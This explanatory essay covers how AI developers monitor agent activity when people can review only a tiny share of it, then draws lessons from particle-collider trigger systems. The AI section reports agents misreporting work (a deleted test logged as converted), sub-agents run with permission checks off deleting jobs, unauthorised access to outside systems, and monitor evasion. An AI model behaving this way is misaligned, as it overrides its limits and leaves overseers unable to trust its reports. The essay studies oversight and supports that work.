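# Monitoring AI agents when only a tiny fraction of their activity can be inspected

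## Why can people inspect so little of what AI agents do?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's code repository. The model writes some text, calls a tool, gets the result and continues from there, sometimes for hours. AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Agents also do things nobody asked for, such as deleting files, getting round access restrictions, or reporting a task as finished when it isn't.

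Monitoring means watching for that kind of behaviour, either during the run or afterwards in the records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the usual arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One AI model checks the actions another model took and the reasoning text in which that model planned them. People review the activity last, and they see very little of it. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a testing organisation, estimate that Anthropic's staff read at most about one in every million transcripts from the company's most-used internal platform.

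### What there is to read

A trajectory is the full record of one agent run: the instructions, the reasoning, every tool call and every result. A transcript is the written form of that record. AISI said it released *Transect* (2026), a tool for reading transcripts, because reconstructing events from a long transcript can take a lot of time and knowledge of the subject.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, an agent was updating a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. It failed to convert one test and deleted it, then ticked off the integration tests as converted in its final summary. The agent openly mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before the summary, so a reviewer would find it by reading the whole transcript but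 not by reading the summary alone. The reviewer would still have to know enough about the code to judge whether removing the test was harmless tidying.

AI agents produce far more text than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues note that, as of August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. In a single project, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through them. On average, reading one agent's output from those 88 hours would take four or five months.

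### Logging, flagging and review

Three separate choices affect whether a person sees what an agent did. Logging means recording the activity. Flagging means marking a piece of activity as suspect, which is done automatically using scores from a program called the monitor, usually an AI model itself. Reviewing means having a person read the activity. A developer can do well at one of these and badly at the next, and the failures look quite different.

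Some agent activity can't be inspected because it was never logged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the report of that name, describes a case in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company has no monitoring record to check this against. A better monitor or a larger review team would have made no difference, because there was nothing for them to review.

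The monitor can miss a real incident, or flag so much harmless activity that the real incidents are hard to find. AISI warns that a model's judgements of transcripts can be wrong or misleading, and advises reviewers to check them against the passages they are based on. This checking takes up human reviewers' time, which is the scarcest resource in the system.

### How much people read

OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that it had run its monitor for five months over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, the trade news site IT Brief UK reported. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity. Many of those came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI keeps for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. A thousand out of "tens of millions" is between 0.001%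 and 0.01%, the same range that Pistillo and colleagues give for the share of trajectories OpenAI escalated for review.

Anthropic does not publish its total number of transcripts, so the total has to be estimated from other figures. The company reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People review about 50 of these, which is 0.00005% to 0.0001% of all transcripts and about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

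This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude and probably no better. The flag figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and cover only the most-used internal platform. The figure of 50 comes from the August risk report, which covers February to July. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two sources describe the same traffic. In their own summary, Pistillo and colleagues are more cautious and write only that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity.

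People at OpenAI and Anthropic look at almost the same number of items each week. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months come to about 46 a week, compared with Anthropic's 50. The share inspected at OpenAI appears ten to two hundred times as large almost entirely because its total is tens of millions of trajectories in five months, while Anthropic's is 50 to 100 million transcripts in a week. The units may also differ, since one company might count a main agent and its twenty sub-agents as one item and another might count them as twenty-one.

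There is a more basic reason for not comparing such numbers, which is that three different quantities go by the name of monitoring:

- Machine coverage is the share of activity that a monitor scores at all. In the period of the August risk report, Anthropic's coverage ran from every completion of some common agent set-ups down to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic, as the commentary on it shows. Those rates are already dated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also from August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.
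- The flag rate is the share that the monitor marks. It depends on where the developer sets the threshold, and the developer can double it in an afternoon while the agents behave exactly as before. Anthropic's 100,000 a week are marks from an automated layer, with further filtering still to come. OpenAI's 1,000 are alerts that already carry a severity grade.
- Human review is the share that people read, and it mostly measures how many staff hours the company spends.

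A company can therefore truthfully report both nearly complete monitoring coverage and a human review rate of one in a million. Neither figure measures how many incidents the monitor would catch. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates the claim that monitors run everywhere from the claim that they would detect a rogue agent, and adds a third claim about whether anyone can trust the monitors.

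Review capacity also grows slowly. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week. They concede that a company could review faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

### What a good monitor does for a small team

OpenAI's count of zero alerts at the highest level could mean that no incident that serious happened, or that the monitor missed one. Telling which requires measuring the monitor against the real incidents, and three standard rates do this.

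Recall is the share of real incidents that a selection keeps. The false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real incidents. The first two describe the monitor, but precision also depends on how common incidents are. People tend to overlook this when they hear that a monitor is "90% accurate".

Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million trajectories a week. In 100 of them, an agent does something serious, such as breaking into another company's system or sabotaging an experiment. The developer logs every trajectory, and a monitor scores each one. The monitor flags 90% of the serious trajectories (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). Reviewers have time to read 50 trajectories a week. Reading all 10 million, at an hour each, would take 250,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

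| Trajectories in one week (rounded) | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Of the monitor's 10,090 flags, 90 are real incidents, a precision of about 0.9%. If the reviewers pick 50 flags at random each week, they will find 0.45 incidents on average, and in nearly two weeks out of three they will find none, even if they recognise every incident they read. They will therefore find only 0.45% of all incidents, although the monitor flags 90%.

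With the monitor, the team finds almost 900 times as many incidents per hour of reading. Without it, 50 trajectories drawn at random each week would contain 0.0005 incidents on average, so the team would find one about every 38 years. Even with the monitor, more than 99% of the incidents go unread.

The general formula shows where improvement has to come from. Write the base rate for the share of all trajectories that contain an incident, here 0.001%. Then:

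precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When incidents are this rare, nearly all flags are false positives, and precision is close to recall × base rate ÷ false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision, to 1.8%, and reviewers would then find 0.88 incidents a week. For half of all flags to be real incidents, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one in about 110,000 harmless trajectories.

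The flag rate of one in a thousand is at the low end of what Anthropic reports, and 50 reviews a week matches both companies. But Anthropic uses a second automated stage to filter out false positives before review, rather than drawing its 50 at random. This should raise the yield, though the public figures don't show by how much. The 100 incidents are purely an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Zhang found severe monitor evasion, meaning that the agent weakened checks on its work without permission, in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset, but in 0.0% of Transluce's own traffic. "Severe" there includes pushing unreviewed code straight to production, a much lower bar than a break-in. At 1.9%, the imaginary developer would have 190,000 incidents a week. About 95% of the same monitor's flags would then be correct, and reviewers would have to choose which 50 to read from about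 171,000 real cases. The definition of an incident therefore determines whether the team's main problem is false flags or too little time to review real ones.

### The same problem in a collider

Particle physics has the best-studied version of this problem. In the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, and almost all of the resulting collisions are of kinds that physicists already know well. The ones they are looking for, such as those that produce a Higgs boson, are extremely rare. The detectors generate far more data than any system could write to disk, so a fast automatic selection, called the trigger, keeps a tiny fraction in real time and the rest is permanently lost. Physicists have spent decades learning to measure what such a selection loses, using much the same quantities as in agent monitoring, though they call recall "efficiency".

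The main difference is that a developer can often store what its agents write, while a collider cannot store all its data. The 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes project make roughly half a terabyte of text, at about four characters a token. That text would take a person several thousand years to read, but it would fit on an ordinary portable drive, though tool results would add to the total.

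Stored transcripts can also be searched again. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, which were found in August to contain a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, still too many for staff to read, and Claude examined these more closely without finding another case as serious.

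Storage is also limited, mostly by policy. Some customers use Anthropic's models on the condition that the company keeps none of their data, and the logs did not cover the work of the employee with the deleted jobs.

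## How does a particle collider decide which collisions to keep?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Its two proton beams travel in opposite directions and cross inside large detectors. Two of these, CMS and ATLAS, are general-purpose detectors used to measure known particles and search for new ones. A third, LHCb, is used mainly to study particles that contain heavy bottom or charm quarks, and it has a rather different trigger.

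The beams cross at most 40 million times a second, or once every 25 nanoseconds. Some places in the beams are empty, so the average is closer to 30 million. In 2024 each crossing in CMS produced an average of 57 proton collisions (CMS Collaboration, *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger*, 2026). Physicists treat everything the detector registers from one crossing as a single event. Gligorov and Doglioni estimate in *Summary of the trigger systems of the Large Hadron Collider experiments* (2024) that recording every event in full would produce up to 40 terabytes of data a second. An experiment typically writes about one gigabyte a second to permanent storage.

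### Four microseconds on custom chips

Suppose one of the collisions produces a W boson, a heavy particle that decays almost at once, in this case into a muon and a neutrino. The neutrino escapes undetected. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, flies through the whole detector and leaves signals in the outer chambers. Its momentum at right angles to the beams is 30 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, the unit physicists use for both energy and momentum). This sideways momentum is the best quick clue to an interesting collision, because most collisions produce particles with very little of it, while the decay of a heavy particle sends its products out sideways.

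The detector's electronics put the data from the crossing into short buffers. Meanwhile, they send some of the data at low resolution to the Level-1 trigger, a system of custom electronics built largely from reconfigurable chips. This data comes from the muon chambers and from the calorimeters, which measure the energy of particles by absorbing them. Level-1 does not use the precise tracks from the inner layers of the detector.

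Level-1 has about 4 microseconds to decide at CMS and 2.5 at ATLAS. Up to 160 more crossings can take place in 4 microseconds, so the buffers have to hold that many events at once. The chips have to work like an assembly line, finishing one decision every 25 nanoseconds. If no selection accepts an event, newer data overwrite it. According to the CMS Collaboration's *Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* (2024), the Level-1 selection for a single muon at CMS required at least 22 GeV in 2018, so the 30 GeV muon passes.

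Level-1 can accept only about 100,000 events a second. The CMS Collaboration explains in *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* (2024) that this limit comes from the electronics that read out the detector. Above that rate, the electronics are still busy when the next event arrives, so the experiment loses data anyway. CMS has since raised the limit to about 110,000, but it is part of the detector's design, whereas CERN can ease the limits on later stages by buying computers and disks. Level-1 therefore has to reject about 299 of every 300 crossings using only coarse, partial data from each.

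### A fraction of a second on a computer farm

Once Level-1 accepts the event, the electronics read out the full data and send them to the high-level trigger, a farm of ordinary computers running a faster version of the software that physicists later use for analysis. The ATLAS farm has about 60,000 processor cores (Toffolin 2026, *The ATLAS Trigger System*). While the event waits in a second buffer, the farm typically reaches a decision within 300 milliseconds, which is more than 100,000 times as long as Level-1 takes.

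Even so, the farm can't run every calculation on every event. At CMS, each selection is a fixed sequence of steps, ordered roughly from fastest to slowest. It starts only if the event has passed a matching Level-1 selection, and it stops if the event fails a step. For the muon, the software first refits the track in the outer chambers with better algorithms. It then looks for a matching track in the inner detector, searching only the region the muon came from because reconstructing all the tracks would take too long. It also checks that the muon is isolated, with few other particles close to it. Muons from W bosons usually are, while muons from more ordinary processes tend to be surrounded by other particles. Finally, the muon must have a momentum of at least 24 GeV. The event passes, and the farm sends it to CERN's computing centre for storage.

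CMS measured an average processing time of 451 milliseconds per event for its 2018 selections. Without Level-1 filtering events first, the farm would need to be about 300 times as large. In 2022 CMS began running some of the steps on graphics processors, which cut the average from 578 to 378 milliseconds in one representative run in 2023.

In a typical 2024 fill (the hours during which one load of protons circulates), CMS kept about 7,000 events a second for physics, or one crossing in 4,300. Toffolin reports about 3,000 a second for the main ATLAS stream. Many descriptions still give 1,000 a second, which was the CMS target between 2015 and 2018. The increase came from better computers and more storage, since the Level-1 limit hardly changed.

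### The trigger menu is a budget

Physicists call the full list of selections the trigger menu. The experiment keeps an event if it satisfies at least one of them. CMS had around 600 selections in its high-level menu between 2015 and 2018, and produced about a dozen versions of the menu a year. Each selection has a threshold, such as a minimum momentum, and accounts for a certain number of the events kept per second.

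Near the start of a fill in 2018, the whole CMS menu kept 1,600 events a second. The isolated muon selection, with a 24 GeV threshold, accounted for 230 of them. Without the isolation requirement, so many ordinary muons pass that CMS had to set the threshold at 50 GeV, and that selection kept 49 events a second. Jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce, are so common at the LHC that the threshold for a single jet was 500 GeV.

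Since the total is limited, any new selection needs room from somewhere. The table below uses thresholds and rates from the 2018 menu, with one invented number: it assumes that raising the muon threshold from 24 to 27 GeV would cut the muon rate from 230 to 165 events a second. The 65 this frees would be enough for two more selections. (The real menu contained all five.)

| Selection | Threshold | Events/s before | Events/s after |
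|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated muon | 24 GeV, raised to 27 | 230 | 165 |
| Isolated electron | 32 GeV | 180 | 180 |
| Missing sideways momentum (a sign of escaping particles) | 120 GeV | 49 | 49 |
| Two tau leptons | 35 GeV each | – | 49 |
| Single photon | 200 GeV | – | 16 |
| Total | | 459 | 459 |

The experiment gives up every W boson whose muon falls between 24 and 27 GeV. Physicists have to judge whether the tau pairs and photons it gains in return are worth that loss.

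Counting the rate is also harder in practice because selections overlap. An event with an isolated muon and a lot of missing momentum satisfies two selections but is stored only once, so a new selection adds only the events that nothing else on the menu would keep. CMS therefore calculates several rates for each of its physics groups. The total rate counts every event that the group's selections keep, and the pure rate counts only those that no other group's selections keep. The shared rate divides the overlap equally among the groups. In 2018 very roughly a third of the budget went to searches for new physics, a third to measurements including those of the Higgs boson, and a third to bottom-quark physics and the groups that study how well the detector measures each kind of particle.

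ATLAS uses most of its budget for general selections that serve many analyses, and adds specialised ones to fill the gaps. It also uses some for events that no analysis is looking for. According to the ATLAS Collaboration's *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (2024), support triggers took up about 15% of the high-level trigger's bandwidth between 2015 and 2018. Physicists use these triggers to estimate backgrounds and to measure what the other selections lose. A much smaller share now goes to anomaly triggers, which select unusual events without a predefined description of them. Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that the anomaly trigger at ATLAS keeps one event every ten seconds.

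Physicists can reduce the resources a selection uses by raising its threshold or by applying a prescale. At ATLAS, a prescale of n gives a selection a 1-in-n chance of running on any particular event, whatever the event contains. Suppose a selection for low-energy jets would keep 10,000 events a second. With a prescale of 1,000 it keeps ten, and each of these counts as 1,000 in later analysis. This works very well for common processes, but it is nearly useless for finding something that happens five times a year, because the prescale will almost certainly discard all five events.

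Operators also change the menu of selections while the collider runs. The beams thin out as protons collide, so selections that needed too much capacity at the start of a fill become feasible a few hours later. ATLAS then switches on lower thresholds for bottom-quark physics to keep the output near its limit. If the rate gets too high, it can replace the main selections with stricter backup triggers. Before installing new trigger software, ATLAS runs it on about a million stored events that cover both common and rare types, partly to predict the resources each selection will use.

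### Scouting and parking

CMS has found two ways to keep more events without more Level-1 output. Scouting saves bandwidth by keeping a much smaller record of each event. Parking saves computing time by storing full events and leaving them unprocessed, for months if need be, until the computers are free. Average rates for 2023, from *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment*, show how much the experiment now relies on them:

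| CMS data stream | Events/s | Size of an event | What CMS stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,700 | about 1 MB | Full detector data, processed after about 48 hours |
| Parking | 2,660 | about 1 MB | Full detector data, processed later |
| Scouting | 17,000 | under 10 KB | Only the particles and jets that the trigger software reconstructed |

CMS first tried scouting in the last weeks of 2011. As the collider improved, CMS had raised its jet thresholds to control the event rate, which was reducing its ability to look for lighter new particles. The high-level trigger was already calculating the energy and direction of every jet to make its decision, so CMS began saving those numbers and discarding the raw data. In 2018, when the beams were near their strongest, the main scouting stream kept 5,970 events a second and used only 45 megabytes a second. The standard muon stream used more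 than ten times that bandwidth for a tenth as many events.

Because these events were so small, CMS could set much lower thresholds. Standard selections for muon pairs required 17 GeV for one muon and 8 GeV for the other, while scouting required 3 GeV for each and kept about a hundred times as many events. In these data, CMS observed for the first time a light particle called the eta meson decaying into four muons, which happens in about five of every billion eta decays. CMS found around 50 such decays, on top of a background of about 17 events. The standard thresholds would have removed most of the low-momentum muons that made this observation possible.

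For most scouting events, CMS keeps only a summary, so nobody can reprocess them later with better software. Jets below 500 GeV have about 10% worse energy resolution in the scouting data than in the standard data. Until 2018, the trigger software also required each scouting muon to leave signals in at least two of the innermost detector layers, so the scouting data from those years cannot show a particle that travelled more than about 11 centimetres sideways from the beam before decaying into muons. CMS dropped the requirement in 2022, but this could not restore the muons missing from the earlier data. To check the summaries, CMS stores both the full data and the scouting record for a random sample of about 1% of scouting events.

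ATLAS has its own version, with 4.5 kilobytes per event against 1.5 megabytes for a full one.

Parking makes the opposite trade to scouting, using more storage and delaying reconstruction. In 2018 parked data took up about 2,000 megabytes a second, twice as much as the standard stream and fifty times as much as scouting. CMS had enough tape to store the events but not enough processors to reconstruct them as they came in, so it waited until 2019, when the collider was off and the farm had spare capacity. Most of the parked events contained a pair of bottom quarks. A muon from one quark was enough to trigger the recording, so how the other decayed did not affect whether CMS kept the event. That gave physicists about 10 billion bottom-quark decays that the trigger had not selected for their content. Comparable CMS data sets from the same period had at most 500 million.

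Parking is the better choice when storage is plentiful but processing is limited, because it keeps the full data for later analysis. Scouting makes sense when storage is also limited, or when interesting events are too common to store in full. Neither can recover anything that Level-1 has rejected. CMS is developing another kind of scouting that would save the coarse Level-1 data for selected particles and jets at the full rate of 40 million crossings a second, according to *Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS* (2026).

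### Why LHCb removed its hardware stage

LHCb used to have a hardware stage too. It selected events containing particles with high sideways momentum and passed on at most a million events a second. LHCb removed this stage for the 2022 restart and now reads out every crossing and selects events entirely in software.

A quick hardware check works less well at LHCb, where the events physicists want are neither rare nor very different from the rest. About one in 160 proton collisions at the LHC produces a pair of bottom quarks (Merk and Tuning, 2026, *The LHCb Experiment*), and charm quarks are more common still. Bottom quarks are also light by LHC standards, so their decay products often have modest momentum. The best sign of a bottom quark is a set of tracks that start away from the collision point, because the particle containing the quark travels a few millimetres before it decays. Finding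 such tracks takes data from the whole tracking system, which the hardware stage did not use.

The upgraded LHCb was due to run with beams that gave five times as many collisions as before. With the output capped at a million events a second, LHCb would have had to raise its thresholds, which would have removed the extra signal. Gligorov and Doglioni show that, of four decays, only the one with muons keeps being recorded in greater numbers as the collision rate rises. The number recorded levels off for the other three, so the extra collisions would have gained LHCb very little for those decays.

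The hardware stage had discarded many useful decays from the start. In a simulation reported in *Roadmap for selected key measurements of LHCb* (2009), it kept 40 to 50% of decays into quark-based particles only, which have no muons, electrons or photons to trigger on. It did far worse on strange particles, which are lighter. According to *Prospects for Measurements with Strange Hadrons at LHCb* (2018), it lost about 80% of their otherwise reconstructable decays into muons, and 90 to 99% of the decays without muons.

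Removing it meant reading out the detector 30 million times a second instead of 1 million. This was feasible because LHCb has two advantages that CMS and ATLAS lack. Its events are only about 100 kilobytes, a tenth of the size of a CMS event, and it does not surround the collision point, so its readout cables can run outside the region it measures.

The new trigger has two stages:

- The first runs on graphics processors. It does a partial reconstruction of all 30 million events a second, including the tracks, and passes on about a million.
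- The second runs on ordinary processors, days or sometimes weeks later. It reconstructs each event to the standard physicists use in analysis and keeps about 100,000 a second, or 10 gigabytes.

A 30-petabyte disk buffer sits between the two stages. A million events a second, at 100 kilobytes each, would fill it in about three and a half days if the second stage removed nothing. LHCb uses the delay to calibrate the detector, because a calibration error would be permanent for much of its physics, where it saves only the reconstructed particles that matter to a decision, much as CMS does in scouting.

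LHCb still has to limit how much data it keeps. The first stage discards 29 out of every 30 events, and around 100 selections share the remaining output. *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (2025) describes software that divides this output among the selections, aiming to maximise efficiency across the whole physics programme, and divides it again whenever conditions change.

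The case for the change is clearer than how much LHCb has gained from it. LHCb collected slightly more data in 2023 and 2024 than in all its earlier years together: 10 inverse femtobarns, a unit that measures the number of collisions, against 9. *A Downstream and vertexing algorithm for Long Lived Particles (LLP) selection* (2025) treats this as a success of the new trigger, but that figure measures how many collisions LHCb recorded data from, not what share of the interesting decays the trigger kept. The 2018 paper forecast that the new trigger would catch most decays of strange particles. The improvement it measured came earlier, between 2015 and 2018, when new software selections raised the overall efficiency for strange particles decaying into two muons about tenfold, from 1–2% or less, with the hardware stage still in place. Better software can therefore help a great deal even behind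 a crude first check, although it can never recover what that check discards.

### Design rules that do not depend on physics

Running cheap checks before expensive ones saves money in any system with far more items than it can examine closely. If a cheap check costs c₁ per item and sends a share p of items to a better check costing c₂, the average cost per item is c₁ + p × c₂. Suppose the developer with 10 million agent runs a week, 100 of them serious incidents, has a cheap check that costs a hundredth of a cent per run and a better one that costs ten cents. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Putting every run through the better check would cost $1 million a week. If the cheap check sends on only 1% of runs, the two together would cost $11,000 a week.

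However, if each check keeps 90% of the incidents that reach it, the two together keep only 81 of the 100. Setting the cheap check loosely is usually worth the extra cost. If it passes on 5% of runs and thereby keeps 98% of incidents, the two checks together keep 88, and the weekly cost rises to $51,000.

A budget should be explicit and measured in the scarcest resource, though it isn't always obvious which resource that is. Until 2018, scouting took less than 5% of the CMS farm's processors and a few per cent of its bandwidth, yet produced more events than the standard and parking streams combined. If the budget had counted events, scouting would have appeared to use more resources than anything else on the trigger menu.

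Using several selections that work in different ways protects against the failure of any one of them. If one selection misses 20% of some kind of event and another misses 30%, and their failures are unrelated, both miss only 6%. A second selection adds much less when the failures are related, as they often are, because both selections can rely on the same faulty sensor or mistaken assumption. When the trigger software crashes or runs out of time before reaching a decision, ATLAS writes the event to a separate debug stream for people to examine. An event that breaks the software may be unusual, so discarding it by default would be a mistake in any monitoring system.

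Finally, every kept item needs a record of which selections it passed and what prescales applied at the time. If a store holds 200 events, 100 from a selection with no prescale and 100 from a selection with a prescale of 50, the first group represents 100 events and the second represents 5,000. Without that record, the two groups look equally common, and nobody can work out how often either kind of event happened.

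## How do physicists measure what a trigger has thrown away?

A trigger leaves no record of the events it rejects, so physicists estimate its recall using events that were stored for some other reason. They check how many of those the trigger would have accepted. If it would have accepted 80 out of 100, it probably loses about a fifth of all events of that kind. Most of the work is finding events that the trigger had no part in choosing.

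### Random samples

The simplest way is to use a random trigger, which reads out the detector at randomly chosen crossings, regardless of what happened in them. Physicists call the result zero-bias data, which *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) defines as events from random filled bunches, meaning crossings in which both beams had protons.

ATLAS now uses a slightly improved version. Some bunches hold more protons than others and produce more collisions, so a fair sample should include them more often. The zero-bias trigger therefore waits for an ordinary electron or photon selection to fire, then records the same bunches one lap of the ring later, as *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* explains. Fuller bunches set off the first selection more often, so ATLAS samples them more often. But the collision on the first lap doesn't affect what happens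 on the second, so the contents of the recorded event are still random. ATLAS keeps about ten of these events a second.

Physicists can run any selection on this sample and see what share it keeps. This is enough for common processes, but a random sample contains hardly any rare events. *Performance of the missing transverse momentum triggers for the ATLAS detector* (2020) describes how the ATLAS Collaboration dealt with this problem. Its random trigger kept roughly one crossing in a million, and almost none of those had much missing sideways momentum, the sign of escaping particles. ATLAS therefore added about one in 100,000 of the events that passed a Level-1 selection with a 30 GeV threshold, and about one in 1,000 of those that passed another with a 50 GeV threshold. It used the random sample to measure the efficiency of the 30 GeV selection, then used events from that selection to measure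 the efficiency of the 50 GeV one. A small random sample can therefore calibrate a chain of selections that reaches events far too rare to appear in the sample itself.

### What a clean random sample rules out

Random sampling also works on AI agents, and it needs no theory of what an incident looks like. Suppose the developer with 10 million trajectories a week draws 20,000 at random, and reviewers read them all and find no incident. Write p for the share of all trajectories that contain one. A single random trajectory is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would be a 1-in-20 stroke of luck:

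(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 20,000 trajectories with no incidents, the limit is 3/20,000, or 0.015%, which allows up to 1,500 incidents in 10 million trajectories. The developer in the example has 100 incidents a week. A random sample of 20,000 would contain 0.2 of them on average and would contain none 82% of the time, so a clean sample barely helps to tell 100 incidents a week from zero.

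Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million clean readings, which is more than 1,100 years of work at 50 reviews a week. Even the 20,000 would take nearly eight years. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every incident they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles, to 3,000 incidents for 20,000 clean readings. Random samples are therefore good for measuring how often common things happen and for showing that a serious problem isn't widespread, but using them to show that it's absent takes a very large amount of reviewing.

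### Counting with weights

Lendermann, Haller and colleagues correct for both a prescale and the selection's own losses by weighting each event by the prescale divided by the selection's efficiency (*Combining Triggers in HEP Data Analysis*, 2009). The sum of the weights estimates the original number of events, and the statistical error is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

If a selection identifies every event it is meant to catch but keeps only 1 in 1,000 of them, each kept event has a weight of 1,000, and five kept events represent about 5,000. The uncertainty on that total is √(5 × 1,000²), or about 2,200. This is 45% of the total, the same relative uncertainty as for a count of five, because multiplying by 1,000 adds no information. If the selection identifies only 80% of such events, each kept event has a weight of 1,250 and the estimated total rises to 6,250.

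A few heavily weighted events can spoil an otherwise precise result. Suppose an experiment runs for two equal periods, each with 1,000 events of interest. It keeps every event in one period and 1 in 100 in the other, which gives 1,000 events with a weight of 1 and ten with a weight of 100. The weighted total is 2,000, with an error of about 320, nearly all of it from the ten. Lendermann and colleagues show that for a given total the error is smallest when all the weights are equal, so they recommend using one average weight for the whole data set. In this example the average weight is 2,000/1,010, or 1.98, and the error falls to 63. This method assumes that the events are equally common in both periods, which is a safe assumption for proton collisions.

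An event can also pass several prescaled selections at once, and then its weight depends on the probability that at least one of them kept it. Suppose an event passes two, with prescales of 10 and 5. Both drop it with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it had a 0.28 chance of being kept and counts as 1/0.28, or about 3.6 events. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Martin (2016), in *Resource usage and rate predictions in the ATLAS High Level Trigger*, describes how ATLAS uses it to test new trigger menus and predict their rates from about a million stored events. ATLAS collects these events by running five extra selections for an hour, ranging from a purely random one to one for very energetic events. The sample is deliberately biased, and the weights correct it to represent ordinary collisions. ATLAS compared its predictions for 957 selections with the rates it later observed,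 and they differed by about as much as statistical error alone would produce.

The method works only if every event had a known, nonzero chance of being kept. Weighting cannot correct for events that could never have been kept.

### Why a threshold is not a sharp line

Because a trigger measures energy only roughly, a selection with a 50 GeV threshold drops some particles above 50 GeV and keeps some below it. If its measurements are typically off by 10 GeV in either direction, it keeps about 16% of particles whose true energy is 40 GeV, half of those at 50, 84% at 60 and 98% at 70. Physicists plot this share against the energy measured later by a slower, more precise reconstruction. The resulting turn-on curve starts near zero, rises around the threshold and levels off at a plateau.

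The curve rises more steeply when the trigger measures energy more accurately. *Triggering on electrons and photons with CMS* (2012) examines a 15 GeV electron selection at Level-1, which received energies only for fairly large blocks of the calorimeter. The curve rose more gradually in the detector's end caps than in the central barrel, partly because electrons had to cross more material to reach the end caps and radiated away some of their energy. Level-1 also didn't correct for the changing transparency of the calorimeter's crystals, which distorted the curve further.

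Efficiency rises very slowly with missing momentum because the trigger has to add up everything in the calorimeter, including every measurement error. At ATLAS, the Level-1 selection with a nominal threshold of 50 GeV reached about 90% efficiency only at 150 GeV. A CMS missing-momentum trigger with a 120 GeV threshold exceeded 95% efficiency only above 250 GeV, according to *Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2*. Anyone who assumed that these triggers recorded everything above their nominal thresholds would badly overestimate what they recorded.

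Physicists can correct for the losses on the slope of the curve, or discard those events and use only the plateau. Discarding is simpler but can remove much of the signal. In one ATLAS study of Higgs bosons, requiring 150 GeV of missing momentum retained 12% of the signal, and requiring 200 GeV retained only 5%. ATLAS moved the plateau about 25 GeV lower without recording more events by calculating the missing momentum in two ways and requiring both results to be high. Badly measured events usually caused a false alarm in only one of the calculations, while real escaping particles tended to show up in both.

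### Testing one trigger with another

To draw a turn-on curve, physicists need many events near the threshold that were recorded whether or not the trigger selected them, and random samples seldom contain enough. They often use events recorded by a second trigger that relies on different information. ATLAS tested its missing-momentum triggers on events, recorded by a muon trigger, in which a Z boson (a heavy particle) decayed into two muons. The missing-momentum trigger uses only the calorimeter, where muons leave very little energy, so it registers missing momentum as if both particles had escaped. Other parts of the detector measure the muons precisely, so physicists know how much missing momentum the trigger should have measured and can count how often it fired.

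Lendermann and colleagues write the general rule as a ratio:

efficiency = events that both triggers selected ÷ events that the reference trigger selected

They also advise experiments to store each selection's decision from before the prescale. If the trigger under test keeps only 1 in 100 of the events it accepts, physicists can use its stored decisions on the reference events to count 100 times as many cases.

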